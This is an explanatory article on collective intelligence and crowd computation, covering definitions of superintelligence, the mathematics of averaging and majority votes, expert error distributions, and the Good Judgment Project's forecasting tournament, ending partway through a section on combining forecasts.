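# Collective intelligence and crowd computation as a route to superhuman problem-solving

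## What would count as a group surpassing individuals

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems or judge questions, measured by the group's output rather than its members' separate abilities. The group can consist of people, AI agents (AI models that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results) or both. In crowd computation, a designer writes a procedure, many minds carry out its steps, and a fixed rule combines the results. Some researchers see this as a route to superhuman problem-solving, arguing that many ordinary minds, organised well enough, may together exceed any single mind. The blogger DRMacIver (2018) argues in *How to build a superintelligence* that groups of people already are superintelligences, and that people build them all the time but hardly anyone designs them on purpose.

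Whether that is true depends on what "exceed" means.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The best-known definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, he defines a collective superintelligence as a system made up of a large number of smaller intellects, with an overall performance across many very general domains that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Skill at one task is therefore not enough. Outperforming a lone human is not enough either, because today's companies, governments and research fields are themselves current cognitive systems. Bostrom sets the threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, and allows that present-day humanity might come close to superintelligence by Pleistocene standards.

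Bostrom distinguishes collective superintelligence from two other forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, Bostrom thinks each form is directly suited to different tasks, but each could eventually produce the others.

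The guide also gives a reason to think that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective superintelligence can, at least as well. A collective needs a task that splits into parts, spends more effort on communication between the parts, and cannot finish any single part as quickly as a fast mind could. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner than one. Ten people would bring ten backgrounds, but the guide argues that a single fast mind could also try varied approaches, one after another. This is a fair comparison of hypothetical machines, but nobody can speed up a human brain tenfold, while any organisation can add people now.

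### Three bars

Much of the disagreement about whether groups are superhuman comes from different comparisons. Suppose member i of a group of n people would score sᵢ on a task when working alone, and the group scores G, with higher scores better.

The weakest standard is that the group outperforms its average member, or G > (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. A family guessing the weight of a suitcase will usually meet this standard by averaging their guesses, since the average tends to be closer to the truth than a typical guess.

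The next bar is for the group to outperform its best member, or G > max(sᵢ). A quiz team clears it when one friend knows football, another knows opera, and together they answer more questions than either could alone. The example comes from *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, an article by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "collective intelligence" for groups that clear this bar.

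The strictest standard requires a group to do something that no individual, inside or outside the group, could do in any practical time. A large hospital meets this standard because no doctor lives long enough to master every procedure it performs in a week.

Each comparison has a limitation. Beating the average member means little if everyone already knows who the best member is, because the group could ask that person instead. A fair test against the best member chooses that person from past results, before the answer is known, because in a group of a thousand guessers somebody will be nearly exact by luck. The highest bar, doing what no individual could do alone, counts greater volume as well as real novelty. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, but this doesn't mean they understand patients more deeply.

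Some researchers set the bar for machines above all of these. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count an AI system as superintelligent only if it outperforms large, well-coordinated collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They judge a collective by the best it could achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group", which allows that on some problems the best result may come from one person.

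### Three ways a group can gain

A group can combine its members' answers to a question using a rule such as a mean, a median or a market price. This improves accuracy because people's errors differ and partly cancel, as they did when Francis Galton analysed a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox. The combined answer is reliably better than the average member's, but only sometimes better than the best member's, because it also includes everyone else's worse answers.

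A group can also search in parallel. Members look in different places or try different ideas, and the group keeps the best result. Its answer to any single problem is then just one member's answer. Over a series of problems, the group still beats each member, because different members find the best answers and nobody knows beforehand who will find the next one. The group gains from having more ideas only if somebody can recognise a good one on sight.

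A group can also divide labour, giving people different parts of a task and combining the results. AI Impacts points to the essay *I, Pencil*, which describes the many separate skills that go into making one pencil, each of them slow to learn. Groups that clear the highest bar usually do so by dividing labour, which works only when the task can be split into parts whose results can be combined.

Real groups mix these, and add some checking of one another's work. AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which Shaw timed individuals and four-person groups on spatial, logical and verbal problems. Groups solved the problems much more often than individuals did, except for the last two, which nobody solved. On those two, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. Other studies in the same survey had similar results, with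 exceptions. Thorndike in 1938 found groups better at completing limericks and solving crosswords but not at composing crosswords. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that pairs and groups of four both beat individuals at a "twenty questions" game, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. Most of these studies compare groups with individuals in general, so they bear mainly on the lowest bar.

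### Why collectives have more to work with

In *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025) propose that all of these gains arise because a collective has more computational resources than an individual. They identify four kinds of these resources.

- Sensory information: the group receives everything its members sense, ΣIᵢ, though some of it overlaps.
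- States, which include memory and location: the group can be in any combination of its members' states, and the arrangement of the members can itself store information. In symbols this is S_c × ∏Sᵢ, where S_c stands for the arrangement.
- Processes: the group has each member's own thinking plus whatever happens between members, F_c + ΣFᵢ.
- Actions: the group can take any combination of its members' actions, ∏Aᵢ.

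A sum over members grows in proportion to their number, while a product grows exponentially. If one pigeon can choose among eight headings, three pigeons have 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 joint choices, but most of these would scatter the flock. One bird also cannot directly process what another remembers. Members have to synchronise, communicate over narrow channels and fit partial results together. The amount of communication needed can rise quickly with group size, since ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Members may also want different things, or leave the work to others.

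Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish gains of degree, where a group does what an individual does but with more resources, from gains of kind, where the group solves the problem by a method that no individual has. Their clearest case of a gain of kind is the golden shiner, a small fish that prefers dark water. Each fish senses only how bright it is where it swims, not the direction in which the light fades, and swims faster in brighter water. Because the fish also stay close together, the difference in speed turns the whole shoal towards the dark.

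According to the same paper, ant colonies choose between nest sites better than single ants when the sites are hard to tell apart, but single ants do better when the choice is easy, because the colony's recruiting process can amplify a few mistaken early assessments. Most of this evidence comes from animals, so applying it to human societies relies on analogy, though a reasonable one.

### Claims that groups are superhuman already

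AI Impacts treats organised groups as existing intelligences that "routinely outperform individual humans", and asks what their history might teach about controlling AI. It also warns that the analogy is limited. Nobody can copy a person or split a human mind into modules, so studying organisations may reveal little about minds built from software.

Daniel Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Axios in *The upside of humans* (2018) that specially organised groups of people could "get to superhuman intelligence first". The article's examples included Foldit, an online game in which players fold virtual proteins, and the human "swarms" of Louis Rosenberg's company Unanimous. Weld doubted that the swarm method would suit every kind of decision and said that the field still had to work out its design principles. His suggestion that groups could get there before AI has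 held up poorly. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues listed AI runs that had constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

In the abstract of his 2025 Columbia University lecture, *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, Microsoft Research economist Glen Weyl calls religions, corporations, markets and democracies the real superintelligences. According to a summary by the Columbia Data Science Institute, he argues that such systems depend on people knowing what others believe and not only what is true, since otherwise they cannot act together even when they privately agree. Weyl concludes that AI should help people and institutions think together. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports his view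 that separating AI from people makes it dangerous as well as unproductive.

AI Impacts and Weyl disagree with Bostrom partly over the meaning of a word. They are plainly right by the highest of the three bars, since markets and hospitals do things that no individual could, but wrong by Bostrom's definition, because he measures a collective superintelligence against these same systems.

### Breadth without insight

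A firm covers more fields and produces more work than one person can, but it may have no insight that its best member lacks. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that a firm can design an entire smartphone because the work divides into pieces that one person can handle. But no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute, and ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity "would probably fail where Einstein succeeded".

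A firm that hires the best person in the world to solve a hard problem reaches that person's level and no further. If it hires specialists in engines, aerodynamics and electronics, its expertise is broader than any human's, but it is only as good at each subject as its specialist. A brilliant suggestion from a lower-ranking employee helps only if the people in charge recognize its value.

The thought experiment about Einstein's ten thousand rivals is loose because it doesn't specify how they would organise their work. One commenter on the AISafety.info article distinguishes minds that merely run side by side from minds whose work somebody has organised, and sees no reason why clever enough organisation could not produce greater depth, or even speed. The golden shiners show that this can happen in principle, but swimming towards the dark is a much simpler task than physics.

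A related objection is that companies do not make reliably good decisions. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* rejects the label "superintelligence" for corporations because economic theory gives no reason to expect their decisions to be efficient, meaning so good that an observer could not expect to improve on them. A strong chess program comes close to that standard for ordinary players, who assume they have missed something when it makes an odd move. People do not trust companies in the same way. A commenter on the AI Impacts article notes that share prices often jump when a firm corrects a mistake that investors had seen for years. The reply is that efficiency is relative, and that a market may be efficient compared with a firm. Still, in each such case the firm did worse than some of the people watching it, and very likely worse than some of its own staff, so an organisation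 can clear the highest bar in its products while missing the middle one in its decisions.

### Scoring forecasts

Researchers can most easily tell which standard a group has met when its output is a number they can check. They mostly use two scores for probability forecasts.

The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Researchers average it over many questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives an election win 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, and some studies still use it.)

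The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The same 80% forecast scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 after a win and ln 0.2 = −1.61 after a loss. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Log, event happens | Log, event does not |
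|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic penalty has no limit, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

Both scores reward honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is zero only at p = q, so reporting any other number makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

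The scores also show whether a group has beaten its average member or its best one. Suppose three people give an event 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The mean of their forecasts is 60%, which scores 0.16, better than the members' average but much worse than the best member's 0.01.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it rains on 70 of the 100 days for which a forecaster said 70%, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. In a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on 50 of those days, 45 of them wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of them wet. This forecaster is just as well calibrated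 but has a better Brier score of 0.09.

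## Why averaging many judgements reduces error

The simplest way to combine judgements is to average them. The statistician Francis Galton published the best-known example in *Nature* in March 1907. Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth had paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest. Galton borrowed the entry cards, threw out 13 as defective or illegible and ranked the other 787. The median, or middle guess, was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the ox's dressed weight of 1,198 pounds.

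Most accounts still repeat those figures, but both are slightly wrong. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) found from the worksheets that the ox weighed 1,197 pounds and the middle guess was 1,208, an error of 11 pounds. Galton's handwritten draft gave the error correctly but miscopied the weight as 1,198. The published article changed the wrong number, 1,208, to 1,207 to make the subtraction work.

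The mean did better than the median. Two weeks after the article appeared, a reader named Hooker worked out from Galton's table that the mean guess was about 1,196 pounds. Galton replied that it was 1,197, but apparently never realised that this was the ox's exact weight.

The typical competitor did much worse. Half the entrants guessed below 1,162 or above 1,236 pounds, and the standard deviation of the guesses was about 62 pounds. Only one person guessed 1,197, so the mean tied with the best of all 787. The crowd was well informed, though, since many competitors were butchers and farmers, and Galton thought the sixpenny fee had kept out jokers.

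### The diversity prediction theorem

Part of the explanation is algebra that holds for any set of guesses. Suppose the true value is T, person i guesses gᵢ, and the mean guess is m. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the guess to the mean and the distance from the mean to the truth:

gᵢ − T = (gᵢ − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives

(gᵢ − T)² = (gᵢ − m)² + 2(gᵢ − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

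Now average this over everyone. The middle term disappears, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − T)² = average of (gᵢ − T)² − average of (gᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the mean guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of those guesses. The social scientist Scott Page popularised this as the diversity prediction theorem.

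Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 110 and 130. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 900, which average 366.7. The mean guess is 110, and the variance around it is (400 + 0 + 400)/3 = 266.7. The theorem gives 366.7 − 266.7 = 100, which is the square of the mean's error of 10. The mean is more accurate than the average member but only as accurate as the best two, who also missed by 10.

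A variance cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, and it is smaller unless everyone gives the same guess. This clears only the lowest of the three bars, beating the average member. Even that depends partly on squaring the errors. If the three people had guessed 110, 120 and 130, the mean would miss by 20, and so would the members on average. The squared error would still fall from 466.7 to 400, but only because squaring gives extra weight to the worst guess. The mean has a smaller absolute error than the members' average only when some people guess too high and others too low.

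Some readers take the theorem to mean that a more diverse group will be more accurate. It doesn't follow, because changing the guesses changes the members' errors as well as their variance. Take the group that guessed 90, 110 and 130, and replace the 130 with 150. The variance rises from 266.7 to 622.2, and the mean now misses by 16.7 instead of 10. If 70 replaces the 110 instead, the variance again rises to exactly 622.2, but the mean misses by only 3.3. The new guess of 70 is a bad one, but it errs in the direction that the group needed. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of Page's work, makes the general point that more diversity alone does not guarantee a smaller error. (The Hong-Page theorem is a separate result about diverse problem solvers.)

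### How often the mean beats the members

Economists' forecasts provide a much larger test than guesses of one ox's weight. Since 1968 the Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has asked a panel of economists every quarter to predict indicators such as output, inflation and unemployment. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that when these economists disagreed more, their mean forecast tended to be worse. This makes sense if harder questions produce both more disagreement and larger errors. The mean beat every individual in less than 2% of forecasts, and it beat most individuals in less than 70%.

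Siqueira Neto and Fontanari (2022) extended the test to 20 indicators and 15,455 contests in *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*. The mean forecast was off by about 20% on average, compared with 22% for a forecaster picked at random, 31% for a standard statistical model and 15% for the contest winners. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari conclude that the wisdom of crowds owes much of its fame to people selectively retelling its successes. They cite an experiment in which the mean guess of the number of sweets in a jar was off by 16.5%, and another in which the mean guess of a book's page count was off by 28.4%.

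Some of the contest winners were no doubt just lucky, and a crowd can rank much higher against individuals over a series of questions. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 experimental treatments, and the average forecast outperformed 96% of the individual ones. One likely reason is that an expert is much more likely to be lucky once than fifteen times. A modest advantage on each question can put the crowd near the top over a long series, and that long-run ranking matters more to anyone choosing a method in advance.

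### Errors that people share

The diversity prediction theorem describes guesses after the fact. To predict how much a larger crowd will help, we need to know how correlated its members' errors are.

Suppose that each person's error has an average of zero over many questions and a variance of s², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus all the covariances. With n people there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing the sum of the errors by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the mean's error is

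[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²]/n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second part, (1 − r)/n, shrinks as more people join, but the first part, r, stays the same. It comes from what the members share, such as data, training or news. If every economist relies on an official figure that later turns out to be wrong, polling more economists will not remove the resulting error.

The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the mean when each person's typical error s is 20.

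| People averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 10.95 | 15.5 | 17.9 |

Increasing a crowd from 10 people to 100 cuts the error of its average by about two thirds if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 and each person's typical error is 20, the same increase only reduces the average's error from 12.2 to 11.1, and no crowd of any size gets below 10.95. In general, n people whose errors have correlation r are as accurate as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] people with independent errors, a number that never exceeds 1/r. That limit is 3.3 people when r = 0.3. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between AI models' errors, which gives a limit of 1.3 models.

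The formula assumes that errors average to zero over many questions. A constant bias b shared by everyone, such as a habit of guessing too high, adds b² to the expected squared error of the average, however many people contribute.

Whether an average can beat the best member also depends partly on how correlated the members' errors are. Suppose an expert's typical error is 10 and a weaker colleague's is 15. If their errors are independent, the average of their two forecasts has a typical error of ½√(10² + 15²) = 9.0, which is better than the expert alone. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average's typical error rises to ½√(10² + 15² + 2 × 0.3 × 10 × 15) = 10.2, and the expert would do better alone.

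### How many economists are enough

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured these effects in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, using predictions of economic growth and inflation from late 1968 to mid-2023. For each group size from 1 to 20, they randomly drew that many forecasters every quarter, averaged the forecasters' errors and calculated the mean squared error over the whole period. They repeated this 30,000 times for each size.

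At the shortest forecast horizon, averaging five economists' forecasts reduced the mean squared error for growth to 84% of a single economist's, and averaging fifteen reduced it to 82%. For inflation, the figures were 66% and 61%. Averaging five forecasts instead of using one cut the typical error from about 4.3 percentage points to 4.0 for annualised growth, and from about 1.9 to 1.6 for inflation.

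The estimated correlations explain why the gains are so modest. They were between 0.80 and 0.84 for growth, depending on the horizon, and between 0.58 and 0.65 for inflation. Diebold and colleagues suggest that forecasters agree more closely on growth because simple models of short-term growth are hard to improve on, whereas inflation is complicated enough that economists approach it in different ways.

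They conclude that 5 to 10 forecasters are enough to get most of the benefit of averaging. This follows partly from the formula. A group of k people achieves a share 1 − 1/k of the largest possible reduction in squared error, so five people achieve 80% of it and ten achieve 90%, whatever the correlation. The correlation determines how much error remains. If the errors were independent, recruiting more people would be worthwhile because it would keep reducing the error toward zero. With economists, most of the remaining error is shared and averaging can't remove it, so an eleventh economist adds very little.

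Diebold and colleagues prove that the formula still gives the exact average over all groups of a given size when economists differ in skill and some pairs think more alike than others. In that case, s² is the forecasters' average error variance and r is their average covariance divided by s². The result describes groups chosen at random, so a carefully chosen group of five could do better than a typical group of ten.

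### Majority votes

A majority vote is also a kind of average. If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the majority answer is the mean rounded to the nearest whole number.

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out in 1785 when such votes can be trusted. His result is the first and simplest of many that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes. It assumes that one of two answers is correct, that every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and that the voters' errors are independent. With an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

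P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters from n. If p is above one half, P rises towards 1 as the group grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards 0.

If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 65% of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows. It is right 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101, so a single voter is more reliable than the majority.

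It is hard for a real group to meet the independence and competence conditions together, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue in *Jury Theorems*. Jurors who hear the same witness are not independent, because a convincing liar can fool them all. Considering each possible body of evidence separately can restore independence, since the jurors' remaining errors are then their own. But some evidence is misleading, and a juror who hears it is more likely to be wrong than right.

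Suppose the evidence is sound in nine cases out of ten, when each juror has a 62.5% chance of being right, and misleading in the tenth, when the chance is 37.5%. Each juror is then right 60% of the time overall. With 11 jurors, the majority is right 74% of the time, compared with 75% if the jurors were independent. With 101 jurors, it is right only about 90% of the time instead of 98%. A million jurors would do no better, because the majority is already wrong in nearly all the misleading cases. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance of a case in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

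Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, because it rests on unjustified assumptions, but they keep the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, extend both points to numerical estimates such as the weight of an ox. They show that the median estimate becomes more reliable as the group grows if people tend to be competent, but that its reliability normally stays short of certainty because some situations mislead everyone.

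### When averages do not settle down

The correlation formula also requires the variance s² to be finite. Some distributions with fat tails don't meet this condition, because extreme values turn up too often. A standard example is the Cauchy distribution, where the average of a thousand independent draws is exactly as scattered as a single draw, so averaging more guesses does not reduce the error.

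Cooke (2025) argues in *Wisdom or Madness* that experts' errors behave this way. His data come from panels of specialists who estimated quantities in their own fields whose true values were known or later became known. For each quantity, an expert gave a median as a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cooke chose the 40 panels with at least ten experts and at least ten such questions, which gave him 698 experts and more than 10,000 forecasts. He measured each error as a multiple of the true value, so guessing 30 when the answer is 10 counts as an error of 2.

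As Cooke added forecasts one after another, the average error never settled, because larger and larger errors kept appearing. Averaging the experts' best estimates first did not fix this. In one case the averaged estimate was off by a factor of about a hundred million. Cooke then removed all the questions with true values below 0.1, because dividing by such small numbers inflates this kind of error, but the running average still kept growing. Larger panels did not have smaller errors, and the averaged estimate was barely more accurate than that of an expert picked at random.

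This is good evidence that expert estimates can be wildly wrong, but weaker evidence about what happens as more people answer one question. The running averages combine estimates about volcanoes, carbon emissions and many other subjects, and Cooke acknowledges that the individual panels are too small to study their tails. His measure also treats underestimates and overestimates differently, because a guess of zero counts as an error of only 1, while the error from an overestimate has no upper limit.

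Lobo and Yao (2025), in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment*, examined 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts and found that large errors are more common than the normal, bell-shaped distribution would predict. The guesses in Galton's Plymouth competition show the same pattern, yet their mean was exactly right. Tails can be fatter than normal without being fat enough to stop averages from converging.

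Cooke advises combining experts' whole probability distributions instead of single numbers. Each expert spreads probability over the possible values. The analyst averages these distributions and takes the median, the point with half the probability on either side. In a panel of ten, an expert with an absurdly high estimate contributes a tenth of the probability, however high the estimate is.

The way judgements are combined can greatly affect the error. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) covers 530 experts in 49 panels. Averaging their best estimates gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their distributions with equal weights and taking the median reduced this to 3.8 times, and giving more weight to experts with better records reduced it to 2.2. Some of the improvement probably comes from using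 a median at the last step rather than from the extra information in the distributions.

*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) reports that adding experts or diversity makes combined point estimates worse but improves the statistical accuracy of panels that give probabilities.

### Mean or median

If one of Galton's competitors had written a million pounds on the card, the mean would have risen by about 1,270 pounds, to more than twice the weight of the ox, while the median would have moved by at most one place in the ranking. This is a strong reason to prefer the median when wild errors are likely.

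The median protects against wild errors, but it can be less accurate than the mean when there are none. For large groups with independent, normally distributed errors, the median needs about 57% more people than the mean to be equally accurate. In the Plymouth data, Wallis found that dropping equal numbers of the highest and lowest guesses only moved the mean away from the right answer and towards the median.

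In the economists' forecasts, choosing the median over the mean made little difference to the size of the error. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari found that the median was closer to the truth in 50.4% of contests. The median ranked better against the participants, beating all of them in 2.6% of contests, compared with 1.5% for the mean. It also always does at least as well as half the participants, because if the truth lies above the median, everyone who guessed at or below the median is at least as far away, and the same holds in reverse. The mean beat most participants in only 67% of contests. Neither method removes an error that everyone shares.

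Dietrich and List prefer the median for two further reasons. A member who thinks the others are guessing too low can raise the mean by exaggerating, but this doesn't change the median if the median is already below that member's honest guess. The mean also depends on the scale. Averaging estimates of an earthquake's strength on a logarithmic scale gives a different answer from averaging them on a linear one, whereas the same estimate is the median on both scales.

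Taking the mean or the median can produce answers that contradict each other when questions are linked. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts each give consistent estimates of a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two. The medians are €106,000 and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. The means also disagree, at €3,090 billion and €3,016 billion. The group could take medians only for output per worker and the number of workers and then multiply them, but the answer would depend on which quantities the group treats as basic.

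## Combining probability forecasts: weights, extremising and selected forecasters

A plain average gives every forecaster the same weight, whatever their record. Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament to find out how much more accurate a crowd could become. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters, asked them for probabilities on the same questions about world affairs and combined the answers however they thought best. The team with the lowest Brier score won.

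The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year.

### Experiments inside the tournament

A typical question asked whether the Italian prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities until a question closed. Over four years, thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts about more than 500 events. The volunteers were not representative of the public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that everyone needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of psychological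 and political tests. Five in six were men.

In its first year, the project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, to discuss the questions in online teams of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market. Some people in each condition also took a 45-minute course, either in imagining scenarios or in reasoning about probability. The probability course worked better. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence.

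At the end of the first year, the project picked the five best performers from each of its 12 conditions, about the top 2%. It called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve.

The table shows individual forecasters' scores in the second year. The scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2. A 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Condition | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
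|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Midway through the period a question was open, training cut the error of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork cut the error of untrained people by about 18%. Superforecasters scored 32% better than trained members of ordinary teams. They were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last week.

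Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, attribute gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teams and markets. The largest gain, 35% over an unweighted average, came from the algorithm that combined the forecasts, and running it took almost no extra effort once the forecasts were in. These percentages have different baselines, so they cannot be summed.

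### Which bars the project cleared

The Good Judgment Project's headline result is that its best combined forecasts did 60% better in the first year, and 78% better in the second, than the simple average of forecasts from a control group whose members worked alone without training. Kokotajlo (2019) quotes these figures from Tetlock in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, and works out that "60% better" means a Brier score 60% lower. The project beat the control group's average member by even more, because the group's average forecast had a better Brier score than its members had on average. The diversity prediction theorem guarantees this when the outcome, 0 or 1, is taken as the true value.

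The gains from training and teamwork in the table were measured by comparing individuals with other individuals, so they are not evidence that a group clears any of the three bars. They show that a person forecasts better after a course or in a team, but not that a group's combined answer beats its members' individual answers.

The best individual in the second year, a superforecaster named Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, while random guessing would have scored 0.53. Kokotajlo reports that the project's combined forecasts did at least as well as the best superforecasters. That is a demanding version of the middle bar, because it compares the combined forecasts with individuals chosen after the results were known. Only about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so the combined forecast was probably a safer choice than any one of them.

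The tournament could hardly test whether a group can do what no individual could, because one person could do nearly the whole task. In the second year, superforecasters answered an average of 95 of the 114 questions that counted towards the scores.

Tetlock also said that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, by 25% to 30%. Both groups were crowds, but market prices combined the analysts' forecasts while a carefully tuned algorithm combined the project's, so some of the gap may be due to the method of combination rather than the forecasters.

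### Skill, effort and a new title

The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's results had been just luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same result two years running. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65, which is high for predictions about politics.

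It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' advantage came from ability. The project gave them both able teammates and a flattering title, and it had no comparison group of similar top performers who continued without these changes. The new conditions may have improved their scores enough to hide some regression to the mean. Tetlock and colleagues raised this problem and proposed experiments to test how well superforecasters would do without the label and how well ordinary forecasters would do with an encouraging one.

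The superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone. Frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy across the project. Better forecasters also tended to score higher on tests of intelligence, political knowledge and willingness to consider evidence against their own views.

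None of this protected them from surprises. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, about what a steady forecast of 15% would earn, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. The better forecasters did worse because they had followed good practice more closely, and averaging their forecasts could not have helped.

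### From many forecasts to one

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, describe the rule that beat the project's other methods in all four years. It averages the forecasts, giving less weight to old ones and more to those from people who had better records or put in more effort. It then extremises the average, which usually means moving it away from 50%.

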